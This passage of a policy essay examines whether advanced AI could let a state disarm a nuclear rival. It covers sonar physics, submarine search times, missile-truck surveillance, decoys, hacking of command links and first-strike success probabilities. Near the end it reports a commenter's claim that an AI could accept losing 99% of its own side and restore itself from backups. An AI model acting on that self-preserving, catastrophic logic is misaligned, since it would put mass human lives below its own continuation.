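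Here the critics' case overlaps with a separate and much larger literature on what happens when a state uses AI in its own nuclear warning and launch procedures. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI in a command system from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. Both measures address a state's own use of AI, so they would not help a country whose submarines a rival had already found.

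Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), writing about automation in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Many studies also examine whether AI systems would themselves be inclined to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counts scores of such projects, funded by the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, among others.

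In his own article, Horowitz connects this literature to the question of whether a deterrent would survive. He tentatively concludes from the evidence so far that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that invite escalation at machine speed. If he is right, persuading Beijing that its deterrent is about to fail would also make the accidents that worry Kimball more likely.

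### What the critics concede

The critics worry most about cyberattack. A cleverer attacker may find it easier to break into a computer network, even though a bunker 700 metres underground is no easier to destroy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking was the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control, and that vulnerabilities almost certainly exist already. He thinks an attack might work by delaying retaliation while other forces hunt down the submarines and trucks. The *Foreign Affairs* essay warns that the risk could grow as states replace analogue and wired equipment with digital systems. Goldstein and Salib say that nobody can hack a warhead directly, but they accept that AI might hack the systems that carry the launch order.

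Weisiger also considers cyberattack the field where AGI is most likely to outperform people. He doubts that cyberattacks could leave an enemy defenceless, because none has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. He adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Much of that argument depends on the word "reliable", because the Stuxnet worm did get into an Iranian enrichment plant that was cut off from the internet, apparently on a USB stick.

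Their most important concession is that AI progress could turn into a military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. Winter-Levy argues that there would then be periods when a deterrent is weak, and that the threatened state may not notice them. Millions of new sensors in the ocean or a vast missile defence system would be hard to hide, and rivals would start work on countermeasures as soon as they saw the construction. But a country that suddenly got much better at analysing the satellite pictures it already collects would show no outward sign of it.

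Rehman has a similar worry about detecting superintelligence itself. Washington learned of the first Soviet nuclear test because weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive samples, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it. He doubts that there will be an equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence. A rival might not know it had fallen behind, and the leader might not be sure how far ahead it was.

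Winter-Levy thinks some obstacles would remain even in a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. An army would still have to test the new systems and rewrite its doctrine, and a leader would still have to be willing to gamble. He mentions Edward Geist's argument that some of the technical problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but says he isn't sure he would go that far. Lalwani said a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on deterrence, and both want governments to take the possibility seriously even if they think it improbable.

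This concession matters a great deal because Aschenbrenner predicts a fast takeoff, and the critics' arguments are most persuasive if progress is gradual. The speed of AI progress may decide whether nuclear retaliation would survive, but the critics mostly don't claim to know how fast it will be. Weisiger says he isn't equipped to judge how likely AGI is to arrive soon.

The other hedges are easy to miss. Goldstein and Salib write that Aschenbrenner "could be right" and that they are unsure. Rehman says it is certainly possible that superintelligence will produce a wonder weapon, and quotes the line about the Conquistadors and the Aztecs from "Superintelligence Strategy" to show what that might mean. In her essay for Perry World House, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example of the hype about military AI. She then says the question has no single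 answer, and mostly limits her discussion to existing AI.

The best-known hedge is the "(probably)" that an editor at 80,000 Hours put at the end of the title *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. It is a fair summary of Winter-Levy's position, since he spoke of "a degree of confidence" that second-strike forces will survive. Neither he nor any of the other critics discussed here gives a number. Their "probably" could mean 60% or 99%, and the difference would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on protecting its submarines.

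## The position that the question is open and must be planned for

Governments have to plan their forces without knowing whether their nuclear deterrents will survive advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and four authors at OpenAI caution governments against assuming that the deterrents will survive. They don't claim that advanced AI will disarm nuclear powers.

Strategists who hold this position often write "maybe" and "it is possible". Most of this hedging is not a concession to the nuclear critics, though it is easy to mistake for one.

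### Telling a hedge from a concession

Suppose one of Large's advisers writes that AI will find all 100 of Small's warheads, and a critic objects that Small moves its missile trucks every night. A year later the adviser writes that AI "might" find the warheads. On that wording alone, his position counts as "narrowed". If he had written that the trucks were a real difficulty and that he had been overconfident, he would have conceded. If he had written that the trucks don't matter because drones will follow them, he would have answered the objection, even if he had used "might" in every sentence.

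An author concedes an objection only when he accepts it in writing and gives up a claim he made earlier. He doesn't have to name the critic. If he puts the objection in his own words and replies to it, he has answered it, although nobody can tell whose version he had read.

Hedged statements also differ in whose claim they put in doubt. A writer who says "AI might not find the submarines" doubts the strategists' claim, while one who says "the submarines might not stay hidden" doubts the critics'. Both may give the same odds, but the second is usually warning against relying on the deterrent.

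### A coalition with military superiority

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use the AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it (the carrot). He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing than to "fight a superior foe".

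Amodei's only nuclear reference in the chapter that sets out this plan is to Atoms for Peace. He writes of a second Cold War with an authoritarian bloc, and names China, but doesn't mention that China has nuclear weapons or ask how they would affect the military superiority he calls the "stick".

How much the omission matters depends on what Amodei wants the superiority to achieve. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when democracies had the upper hand. The United States became the dominant power then even though the collapsing Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. If Amodei wants only that kind of upper hand, his plan requires only subnuclear dominance, which critics such as Goldstein and Salib already accept the winner of the race might get. But a China that kept its arsenal could also refuse the bargain, much as North Korea has refused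 others, and Amodei doesn't explain what the coalition would do then.

This essay came out five months before the first detailed nuclear critique, so none of the labels for replies fit it. It still matters for judging his later work, because he made no claim about nuclear arsenals in it and so had nothing specific to withdraw afterwards.

The plan did attract a named opponent. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security interests.

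### Amodei on the nuclear deterrent

Amodei discussed nuclear deterrence in his next long essay, published on 26 January 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, highlighted its warning that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. The "country of geniuses" is his term for a huge number of brilliant AI systems working together. A century includes the whole nuclear age, so Amodei apparently ranks this threat above the Soviet arsenal.

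In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries most about the Chinese government using such a system to dominate other countries. He then lists arguments against worrying. The first is that a country threatened with conquest by autonomous weapons can always threaten a nuclear response. He replies that he is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent".

He suggests that powerful AI could find and strike submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. Rodriguez listed three routes two months later, when she introduced her interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani. His list includes two of them, omits missile defence, and adds influence operations.

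The satellite attack would do less than the others. A country that lost its warning satellites might not be able to launch before incoming missiles landed, but its submarines could still fire afterwards. The attack would help an aggressor only if the aggressor could also deal with the submarines. On its own, it would be more likely to cause a panic, because a government that suddenly loses its warning satellites has good reason to think missiles are on the way.

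Amodei also describes two ways of getting around a deterrent that still works. A country might fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without an obvious moment for a nuclear response, roughly as the Chinese government does in *AI 2027*. Or the attacker might send a drone swarm, betting that the defender would not respond with nuclear weapons. In a footnote, he says it is unclear whether "we" would use nuclear weapons against a swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering the country.

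The critics have a good reply to the second, because a swarm about to conquer a country threatens what Winter-Levy expects a nuclear power to defend. For much of the Cold War, NATO threatened to answer a conventional Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union never tested the threat. Propaganda is harder for the critics to answer, because nobody knows whom to retaliate against or when.

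Amodei grants that these methods may not be feasible and that the deterrent may still be effective, but he thinks the stakes are too high to take the risk. Like the case for MAIM, this precautionary argument requires only a modest probability that the danger is real.

Beijing can use the same argument. Amodei wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and datacenters. A Chinese official who isn't totally sure about China's deterrent could conclude that the stakes are too high, and recommend sabotage or more warheads. Amodei comes close to this point in the footnote about bluffing, where he says that differing assessments of the deterrent might destabilise nuclear conflict, but he doesn't apply it to his own policy of building a lead.

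The critics would probably welcome one piece of his advice, that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure against powerful AI. But he writes that nobody knows what such an AI will be able to do or which defences will work. This partly answers the objection that rivals adapt, since he expects them to try but doubts their efforts will be enough.

A few lines later, Amodei makes a stronger claim about countermeasures in general, arguing that only a country with comparably powerful AI will be able to defend itself against drones, hacking and propaganda. If he means to include nuclear forces, this contradicts Winter-Levy's point about low-technology protection. Amodei doesn't discuss decoys, and building a convincing fake truck does not seem to require powerful AI. His argument is much better for hacking, where the cleverer side can find a flaw that the other side doesn't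 know it has.

The general objection that nuclear weapons will protect a country that falls behind counts as "answered" here, because he states it fairly and gives reasons to doubt it. The passage isn't a concession, because he doubts the deterrent and, right after granting that it may survive, advises against relying on it. It isn't a narrowing either, because his 2024 plan made no claim about deterrents that he could later weaken. He doesn't address the redundancy of arsenals or the impossibility of rehearsing a first strike here.

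It is unclear whose version of the objection he had in mind. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's essay had been out for five months, but he names neither them nor any other nuclear critic in the passage on deterrence or in his footnotes. He does name opponents on other subjects, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun. He also thanks Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has led the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy's employer, for comments on a draft. He could easily have heard the argument through Cuéllar, but the acknowledgement isn't evidence that he did.

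### The doubt disappears again

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei wrote that AI resets geopolitics as a whole, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He imagined a country of 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research, among other tasks. He wrote that a nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

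Three years is also the upper end of the lead that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. The comparison has the same gap as his comparison with Iraq, because neither the swordsmen nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Amodei briefly addressed this in January, but his later essay does not mention nuclear deterrents. Its proposals for mutual defence cover cyberdefence, drones, manufacturing, classified computing, research and intelligence, but omit his earlier advice to make nuclear forces more secure.

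The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, read the essay as Cold War logic. The essay does include rival blocs and export controls, but it lacks mutual assured destruction, which was also part of the Cold War.

This essay counts as "restated" on the broad claim that a lead in AI brings military dominance, because Amodei repeats the claim after critics had raised the nuclear objection and this time doesn't address the objection. He may have thought the January passage was enough. These labels cover his essays only up to this one, so they exclude "We Must Pace the Frontier", which he published in September 2026.

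Anthropic has been more careful than Amodei about what a lead would bring. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) recommends measures that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. But it warns that the word "race" can suggest a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and instead describes a continuing contest for advantage. This falls well short of claiming that the winner could disarm everyone else. It would be a mistake to treat it as a concession by Amodei, because he compared swordsmen with Marines that same year, the company published the paper, and the sentence about finish lines isn't about nuclear weapons.

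### What OpenAI asked the experts

OpenAI's *AI and International Security* came out on 6 February 2026, eleven days after Amodei's January essay. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, along with experts on AI and the economy, and tried to work out which technical questions matter most. They do not forecast when AI will reach a given level.

They thank 18 people for speaking with them. Several would count as nuclear experts even on a strict definition. Marv Adams used to run the programmes that maintain American warheads. Thom Mason directs Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Two of his deputies also took part, as did a senior director at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. The list also includes Horowitz, Shanahan and the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster.

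The interviews were an unusually good opportunity to ask people who understand nuclear weapons whether an AI could disarm a nuclear power. If the interviewees were asked, the paper doesn't report their answers. It quotes one of the Los Alamos deputies on fusion energy and cheap electric cars, and Shanahan on AI becoming a "central driver of strategic stability", but none of the quotations addresses whether a second-strike capability would survive. The paper also doesn't include the interview questions or say how many interviewees held each view. The interviews are evidence of little more than experienced officials' uncertainty.

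According to Pruet and colleagues, nobody they spoke with was confident of predicting this future or thought that the best course of action was known. Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

The OpenAI authors describe earlier strategy texts briefly and neutrally. They credit *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* with examining how even a small initial lead could become a decisive advantage. They say "Superintelligence Strategy" goes further by arguing that the threat of one state dominating, or losing control of its AI, calls for a new security regime. They also cite two RAND studies (the collection on the AGI race and a 2026 report on competition in future warfare) as exploring several perspectives. In their account, RAND treats the question as open.

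Edward Geist, a critic who expects AI to help with deception as well as detection, co-wrote the 2026 report. Pruet and colleagues cite the report but don't explain his argument, so the citation can't count as a reply to it.

Agreement among these institutions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read each other's drafts tend to share the same uncertainties. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was one of OpenAI's interviewees, and Amodei thanks him for comments on *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

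### Decisive advantage as an unanswered question

Pruet and colleagues treat decisive advantage as something that might follow from the answers to other questions. One is whether AI will become better than people at strategy and negotiation. Another is how much computing power a country needs to reach important thresholds, and whether having ten times as much as an adversary would let it make discoveries decisively faster.

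Their section on deterrence focuses on whether AI will greatly speed up the science behind weapons and defences. They list advances that could upset the balance, such as coatings that hide aircraft from radar, new ways to detect submarines, and mathematical breakthroughs that defeat encryption. They also note that surveillance and stealth may advance in competition, leaving everyone less certain about second-strike forces. This is the closest the section comes to the objection that rivals adapt.

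The OpenAI authors present two views of how AI could affect the speed of science. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow progress if its good predictions let researchers keep using flawed theories for longer. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. This tenfold speed-up is about the pace that Aschenbrenner assumes for military technology, but it is a company goal that nobody has achieved. The OpenAI authors think the case for a substantial effect is getting stronger, but they say that very few measurements exist and that there is no sound way to project them forward.

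They are more definite about why the answer matters. They imagine a nation that is permanently behind its rival in AI and must choose between waiting and attacking the rival's AI programme. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, attacking is worse for it than waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage, it has a much stronger reason to attack while it can.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Small thinks there is a 10% chance that Large's AI programme will give Large a decisive advantage, and values the resulting loss at 100. Small's expected loss from waiting is then 10. If its expected loss from sabotaging Large's datacenters is only 5, including whatever Large does in return, Small should attack. Now suppose Small is sure that its warheads will survive. It might still lose influence and allies, but not its capital, so the loss from Large's advantage falls from 100 to 30.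 The expected loss from waiting falls to 3, which is less than the 5 from sabotage, so Small is better off waiting.

The example in the OpenAI paper doesn't include nuclear arsenals, but its numbers illustrate how the dispute over deterrence could matter. Convincing Small that its deterrent will hold could prevent an attack even if nothing else about AI became more predictable.

Pruet and colleagues also consider "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things and ordinary at the rest. Their example is cybersecurity, which is also the field where Winter-Levy and Weisiger are least confident. A state with spiky AI might be able to break into a rival's command network and still not know where the rival's submarines are.

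To help settle the question, the authors want large studies of AI's effect on science and better information from AI companies. They also propose tracking how much AI output a country can sustain, and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in the conclusion that governments need its help, but it is hard to see who else could supply much of this information.

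These writers had not previously claimed that AI would disarm anyone, so their uncertainty is a separate view from Aschenbrenner's. It doesn't weaken his "likely", and he isn't responsible for it.

### Slow armies

The OpenAI interviewees often said the hard part would be getting armed forces to use AI at all. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought AI's military impact would depend more on assimilation than on the technology itself. He said a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". Another expert said officials had plenty of information but lacked a "visceral belief" in what it implied.

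Winter-Levy treats much the same observation as reassuring, even for a very fast takeoff, but Pruet and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They say that much of the argument about timing is now about whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, and that both are very short for institutions that change slowly. They suggest that uncertainty may have produced a period of "false stability", in which costly preparations seem premature because nobody knows whether they are necessary.

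Slow deployment hinders both sides, so it doesn't determine who wins. Large may take a decade to fill an ocean with sensors, and Small may take as long to replace its submarines. The danger is greatest where the attacker can move quickly and the defender can't. Anthropic claims that a regime with a new AI capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms could field it in "weeks, not years". This is plausible for software flaws, because an attacker can use one as soon as its AI finds it, but much less plausible for swarms, because someone has to build the drones first.

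The defender also might not see what the attacker is doing. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a datacenter with almost nothing visible from outside. They point out that weapons programmes used to need many people and a lot of money, which gave rivals some transparency. A slow military can still prepare for a threat if it gets enough warning, but Small would have no reason to hurry if it didn't know that Large had discovered anything.

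## Whether submarines and mobile missiles could be found

Silos don't move, so the argument about finding nuclear weapons is mostly about submarines and missile trucks. In a brief objection to Aschenbrenner, Goldstein and Salib wrote that AGI may improve sensors dramatically, but that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. The strength of this objection depends on distances and search times, which neither they nor Aschenbrenner give.

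### Why a submarine is hard to hear

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly search by sound. Passive sonar picks up the submarine's own noise. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it can steer clear.

In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, an expert on submarine warfare at the Brookings Institution, reproduces Chinese estimates of how far away American passive sonar could detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, which is near Okinawa and 250 kilometres wide. An array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a much longer array on the seabed would do so at 5 to 63 kilometres.

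The estimates vary so much because sea conditions vary. Off Hainan Island, a small change in direction can alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. Ocean warming may also be making submarines harder to find. According to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*, NATO scientists found that warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers, which could sharply reduce sonar ranges in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

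Even when a submarine is within a sensor's range, software has to separate its faint signal from background noise, and over a large area it may make millions of such decisions an hour. A more sensitive setting misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. Adding sensors also increases the number of false alarms. If each sensor raised one a year, a network of 100,000 would raise about 270 a day.

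A dense network might work, because neighbouring sensors can check each other. But Stefanick cites a theoretical result that, above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Even a superintelligence, then, might not be able to sort out the data. The threshold differs from system to system, so the result doesn't prove that any particular network would fail.

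### How long a search would take

Stefanick works through an example in which ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines across 3 million square kilometres. He assumes, in the hunters' favour, that they know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometres and never get a false alarm, and that nobody interferes with them.

At 10 kilometres an hour, each hunter sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, or 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters share each region of 600,000 square kilometres, so covering it takes 1,500 hours, or about 63 days. The hunters would find all five targets in that time if the targets stayed still.

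But a moving submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after time *t* is then roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 63 days of the simple sweep. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three times as long as that sweep, which Stefanick rounds to 180 days, and reaching 99% takes more than four times as long. Even with a 95% chance of having found each submarine, the chance of having found all five is only about 77%.

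The example shows roughly how much AI would have to improve the search. If AI doubled the detection range, the search would take 90 days instead of 180. To finish in one day, the hunters would need a 180-fold improvement in some combination of range, speed and numbers. American submarines are even harder to find, because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. The same ten hunters would need almost two years to sweep 30 million square kilometres once.

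Hunting missile submarines is also risky, because Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", waters near home that they can fill with their own sensors, mines and aircraft. If those defences detect hunters at twice the rate that hunters detect missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection two times out of three.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally.

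The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* disagrees, arguing that underwater drones are cheaper than crewed submarines, dive deeper and last longer, so drone designers will always respond faster than submarine designers. In the *South China Morning Post*, Chen reported on a recent Chinese study of an AI-driven submarine-hunting system from the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, under a headline that put a submarine's chance of survival at 5%. That figure means little without the size of the area in which the hunt began. Helicopters normally follow up a first detection by something else, so even if a submarine had only a 5% chance of surviving a hunt, it might be very unlikely to face one.

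### Missile trucks

A missile truck is much easier to see than a submarine, and radar satellites can image it through cloud. But the truck can drive away between one satellite pass and the next, an interval called the revisit time.

Suppose one of Small's trucks averages 60 kilometres an hour and Large observes it once an hour. Between observations, the truck could move anywhere within a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. If Large observes it every ten minutes instead, the circle shrinks 36-fold, to about 314 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further. But the area grows with the square of the truck's speed, so doubling the speed gives Large four times as much ground to search. This is why Winter-Levy counts faster trucks as a serious countermeasure.

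Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that in most unclassified models, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a missile truck might be. The size of that area matters because the attacker has a limited number of warheads. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area by orders of magnitude. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can get through. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train an AI on.

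Crews can hide trucks under bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Hiding in a tunnel works only if nobody saw the truck go in, and under continuous surveillance Large would know which tunnel to hit. Small's best response might then be to create gaps in the surveillance. Lalwani mentions that a state could shoot down satellites in a crisis, though she concedes that this would be provocative.

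Decoys work even against continuous surveillance. If a small country has 20 real missile trucks and 180 convincing dummies, a larger rival can track all 200 perfectly and still not know which 20 are real. AI could help spot dummies that were too light or drove oddly, but it would not help much against good copies.

Neither Lalwani nor Winter-Levy gave detection rates or revisit times, so their case that missile trucks would survive is much less precise than Stefanick's case for submarines.

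### Better analysis and more sensors

Large could improve its analysis overnight by installing better AI, but it could not install a new sensor network across an ocean that quickly. Much of the data useful for finding missile trucks may already be in Large's archives. Most of the data for finding submarines isn't, because AI can't detect a submarine in recordings if no microphone was close enough to pick it up. A sudden advance in AI would therefore probably endanger trucks before submarines. That would worry Russia and China more than the United States, which has no missile trucks.

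Better analysis could still help find submarines in two ways. It could pull fainter sounds out of existing sonar recordings, as Sanchez expects, though Stefanick doubts that this will make up for quieter submarines. It could also predict where submarines will be from their operators' habits, unless the navy notices those habits and varies them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations".

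Other sensors have short ranges or need favourable conditions. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance falls with the cube of the distance and is detectable only within about a kilometre. Some researchers claim a range of 6 kilometres for new quantum devices, which would require 216 times the sensitivity. Satellite radar can sometimes detect a submarine's wake on the surface, but is much less likely to if the submarine is deep and slow. Lasers can't penetrate cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

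An attacker that can't extend the range of its sensors could try to put them everywhere. Stefanick considers drones that follow submarines across 10 million square kilometres, handing over to one another as their energy runs out. The drones would have to be within about 10 kilometres of each other to communicate, so the attacker would need around 100,000 at sea at any time. *AI 2027* guessed that a few thousand might be enough, but that would require drones that could follow a submarine for a whole patrol. One Chinese analysis gave a large drone with an experimental power system a range of about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, enough for less than two weeks. A nuclear reactor would give a drone enough endurance, but Stefanick thinks that a drone with a quiet one would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

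Stefanick calls 100,000 drones impractical, which is surely true for any existing navy, but Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build billions. A billion drones spread over 10 million square kilometres would be 100 per square kilometre, so sound would hardly have to travel. If those factories existed, Goldstein and Salib's point about churning seawater would be much weaker. The attacker would still have to power the drones, connect them, deal with their false alarms, and get them into hostile waters.

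### An argument older than AGI strategy

Nuclear scholars were debating whether hidden forces could be found years before the AGI strategists took up the question. In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Lieber and Press argued that more accurate weapons were making hardened silos less safe and better sensors were making hidden forces easier to find. Their argument did not depend on superintelligence, so the strategists could have cited it to show that the trend already supported their case.

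Cote (2019) warned against generalising about submarines, because their survival depends on whose they are, who is looking for them, and what technology each side has. The Cold War supports his view. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and American submarines often followed them. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American submarines were quieter and had direct access to the oceans.

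This history supports both sides. Soviet submarines were vulnerable for years, which is evidence against calling submarines invulnerable. But the American advantage came from particular Soviet weaknesses, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China. Scholars had not settled the question when AGI strategists took it up. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, called it "a matter of great and growing contention".

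### OpenAI's century of progress

Pruet and colleagues open their OpenAI paper with a hypothetical about submarines. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The next ten years would bring a century of progress, so the science of 2040 would be what people had expected for 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deploys, the science would be 50 years beyond what the Navy could have expected at the end of that submarine's life. The 50-year figure implies that the submarine would retire around 2080.

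The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the factor of ten, which Pruet and colleagues present only as a supposition. If progress ran at *r* times the old rate, science in 2040 would reach the level once expected for 2030 + 10*r*. Twice the old rate would bring it only to the 2050 level, and reaching the 2080 level by 2040, when the last submarine deploys, would take five times the old rate. Still, at twice the old rate, science would reach the 2080 level in 2055, when a good part of the fleet's service life would remain. The warning to naval planners therefore holds even if progress is much slower than the paper supposes.

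A century of progress in sensing also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a submarine. Sonar has improved for decades, but Stefanick says its passive detection range appears to be shrinking because submarines have become quieter. A magnetic sensor that works at 1 kilometre would need to be a million times as sensitive to work at 100 kilometres. The submarine's signal would then have to stand out from natural disturbances and any decoys, and Stefanick expects very sensitive magnetic sensors to be easy to deceive.

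Pruet and colleagues say their example is not purely speculative. Researchers already use AI to separate magnetic signals from noise, and generative AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such materials would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. This is a sensible way to build a large network of short-range sensors, but it doesn't show that a submarine gives off a signal detectable from far away.

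### What the strategists have said about the physics

The strategists' texts differ a good deal in how far they deal with the physical objection.

- Aschenbrenner named no signal for his sensors to detect, so he did not anticipate the point about seawater. Billions of drones could get around it, but he didn't explain how they would work underwater.
- Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not anticipate the objection either, because they didn't say what would make their "transparent ocean" transparent.
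- Kokotajlo and colleagues partly anticipated it. Drones that follow submarines closely don't need to hear them from far away. They do need to find them first, and the footnote in *AI 2027* gives no method.
- Amodei's January 2026 essay came out ten months after Goldstein and Salib's article but gave no physical mechanism for finding submarines, so his answer to the general objection about deterrence doesn't cover this one.
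- Pruet and colleagues answered part of it, though they replied to no named critic. Magnetic sensing avoids the problem of sound in seawater, but they did not discuss the size of the search area, false alarms or decoys.

Pimpale went further and wrote a feasibility study of a disarming strike.

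## Whether a first strike could be complete enough to risk

In the June article that summarises the study, Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at once: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. So even an attacker that had found every submarine and mobile launcher would still need to destroy nearly the whole arsenal within minutes. Critics object that there are too many weapons to destroy that quickly, and that no leader could know beforehand whether the plan would work.

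### How many weapons would survive

For example, suppose Small has *n* weapons in separate places, and Large destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of surviving weapons is *n*(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*^*n*.

If Small has 400 weapons and *p* is 0.99, Large should expect four to survive, and its chance of destroying them all is only about 2%. If *p* is 0.999, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.4 and the chance of destroying them all rises to about 67%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, Large could miss no more than about one weapon in 3,800 on average.

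Large can raise *p* by aiming several warheads at each target. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99% chance and three have a 99.9% chance, as long as they fail independently. Pimpale's full study describes a 2006 plan for an American strike on Russia in which Lieber and Press assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 aimpoints. Extra warheads help against guidance faults and duds, but if a missile truck has driven away, every warhead aimed at it will miss.

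Some weapons also matter more than others. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed every silo and truck but missed one submarine would have failed badly.

Pimpale's best answer is a peacetime attack without warning, when trucks are in their garrisons, bombers are on their airfields and most submarines are in port. Only the few submarines at sea are then in unknown positions. If there are five, Large would need a 98% chance of destroying each one to have a 90% chance of destroying them all, which is a much easier standard than one miss in 3,800. But this assumes that the attack on everything else, including hundreds of silos with missiles ready to launch, is almost certain to succeed.

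### How much retaliation a leader would accept

Nuclear specialists disagree about whether the attacker needs to destroy every weapon. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% (40 weapons out of 400, for example) would still devastate the United States.

The other view, called damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy called the threshold for unacceptable damage a political question that is very difficult to settle in advance. Rodriguez, the interviewer, found the case fairly compelling, because an attack with five weapons is very different from one with 300.

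Damage limitation is a much better argument for striking when war seems unavoidable than for starting a war. A president who expects 400 warheads that night has a strong reason to reduce them to 40, but one considering a surprise attack in peacetime is comparing the loss of two cities with the loss of none.

Some attackers might accept that loss anyway. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments and states already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI could tolerate losing 99% of its own side if it completely destroyed the enemy, because it could restore itself from backups. The essay's author agreed that such an attacker would need a smaller lead, but expected a democratic United States to strike only if it was almost certain to escape catastrophic retaliation.

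### When weapons fail together

The calculation changes if the weapons don't fail independently. Suppose Large has a 99% chance of disabling all 400 weapons with one attack on Small's command links, and a 1% chance of disabling none. The expected number of survivors is still four, but the chance that none survives rises from 2% to 99%.

Hacking is the strategists' best route to a disarming strike, because one successful hack could replace 400 accurate hits. It also changes the consequences of failure, because in the 1% of cases where the hack failed, Large would face 400 working weapons and a government that knew it was under attack.

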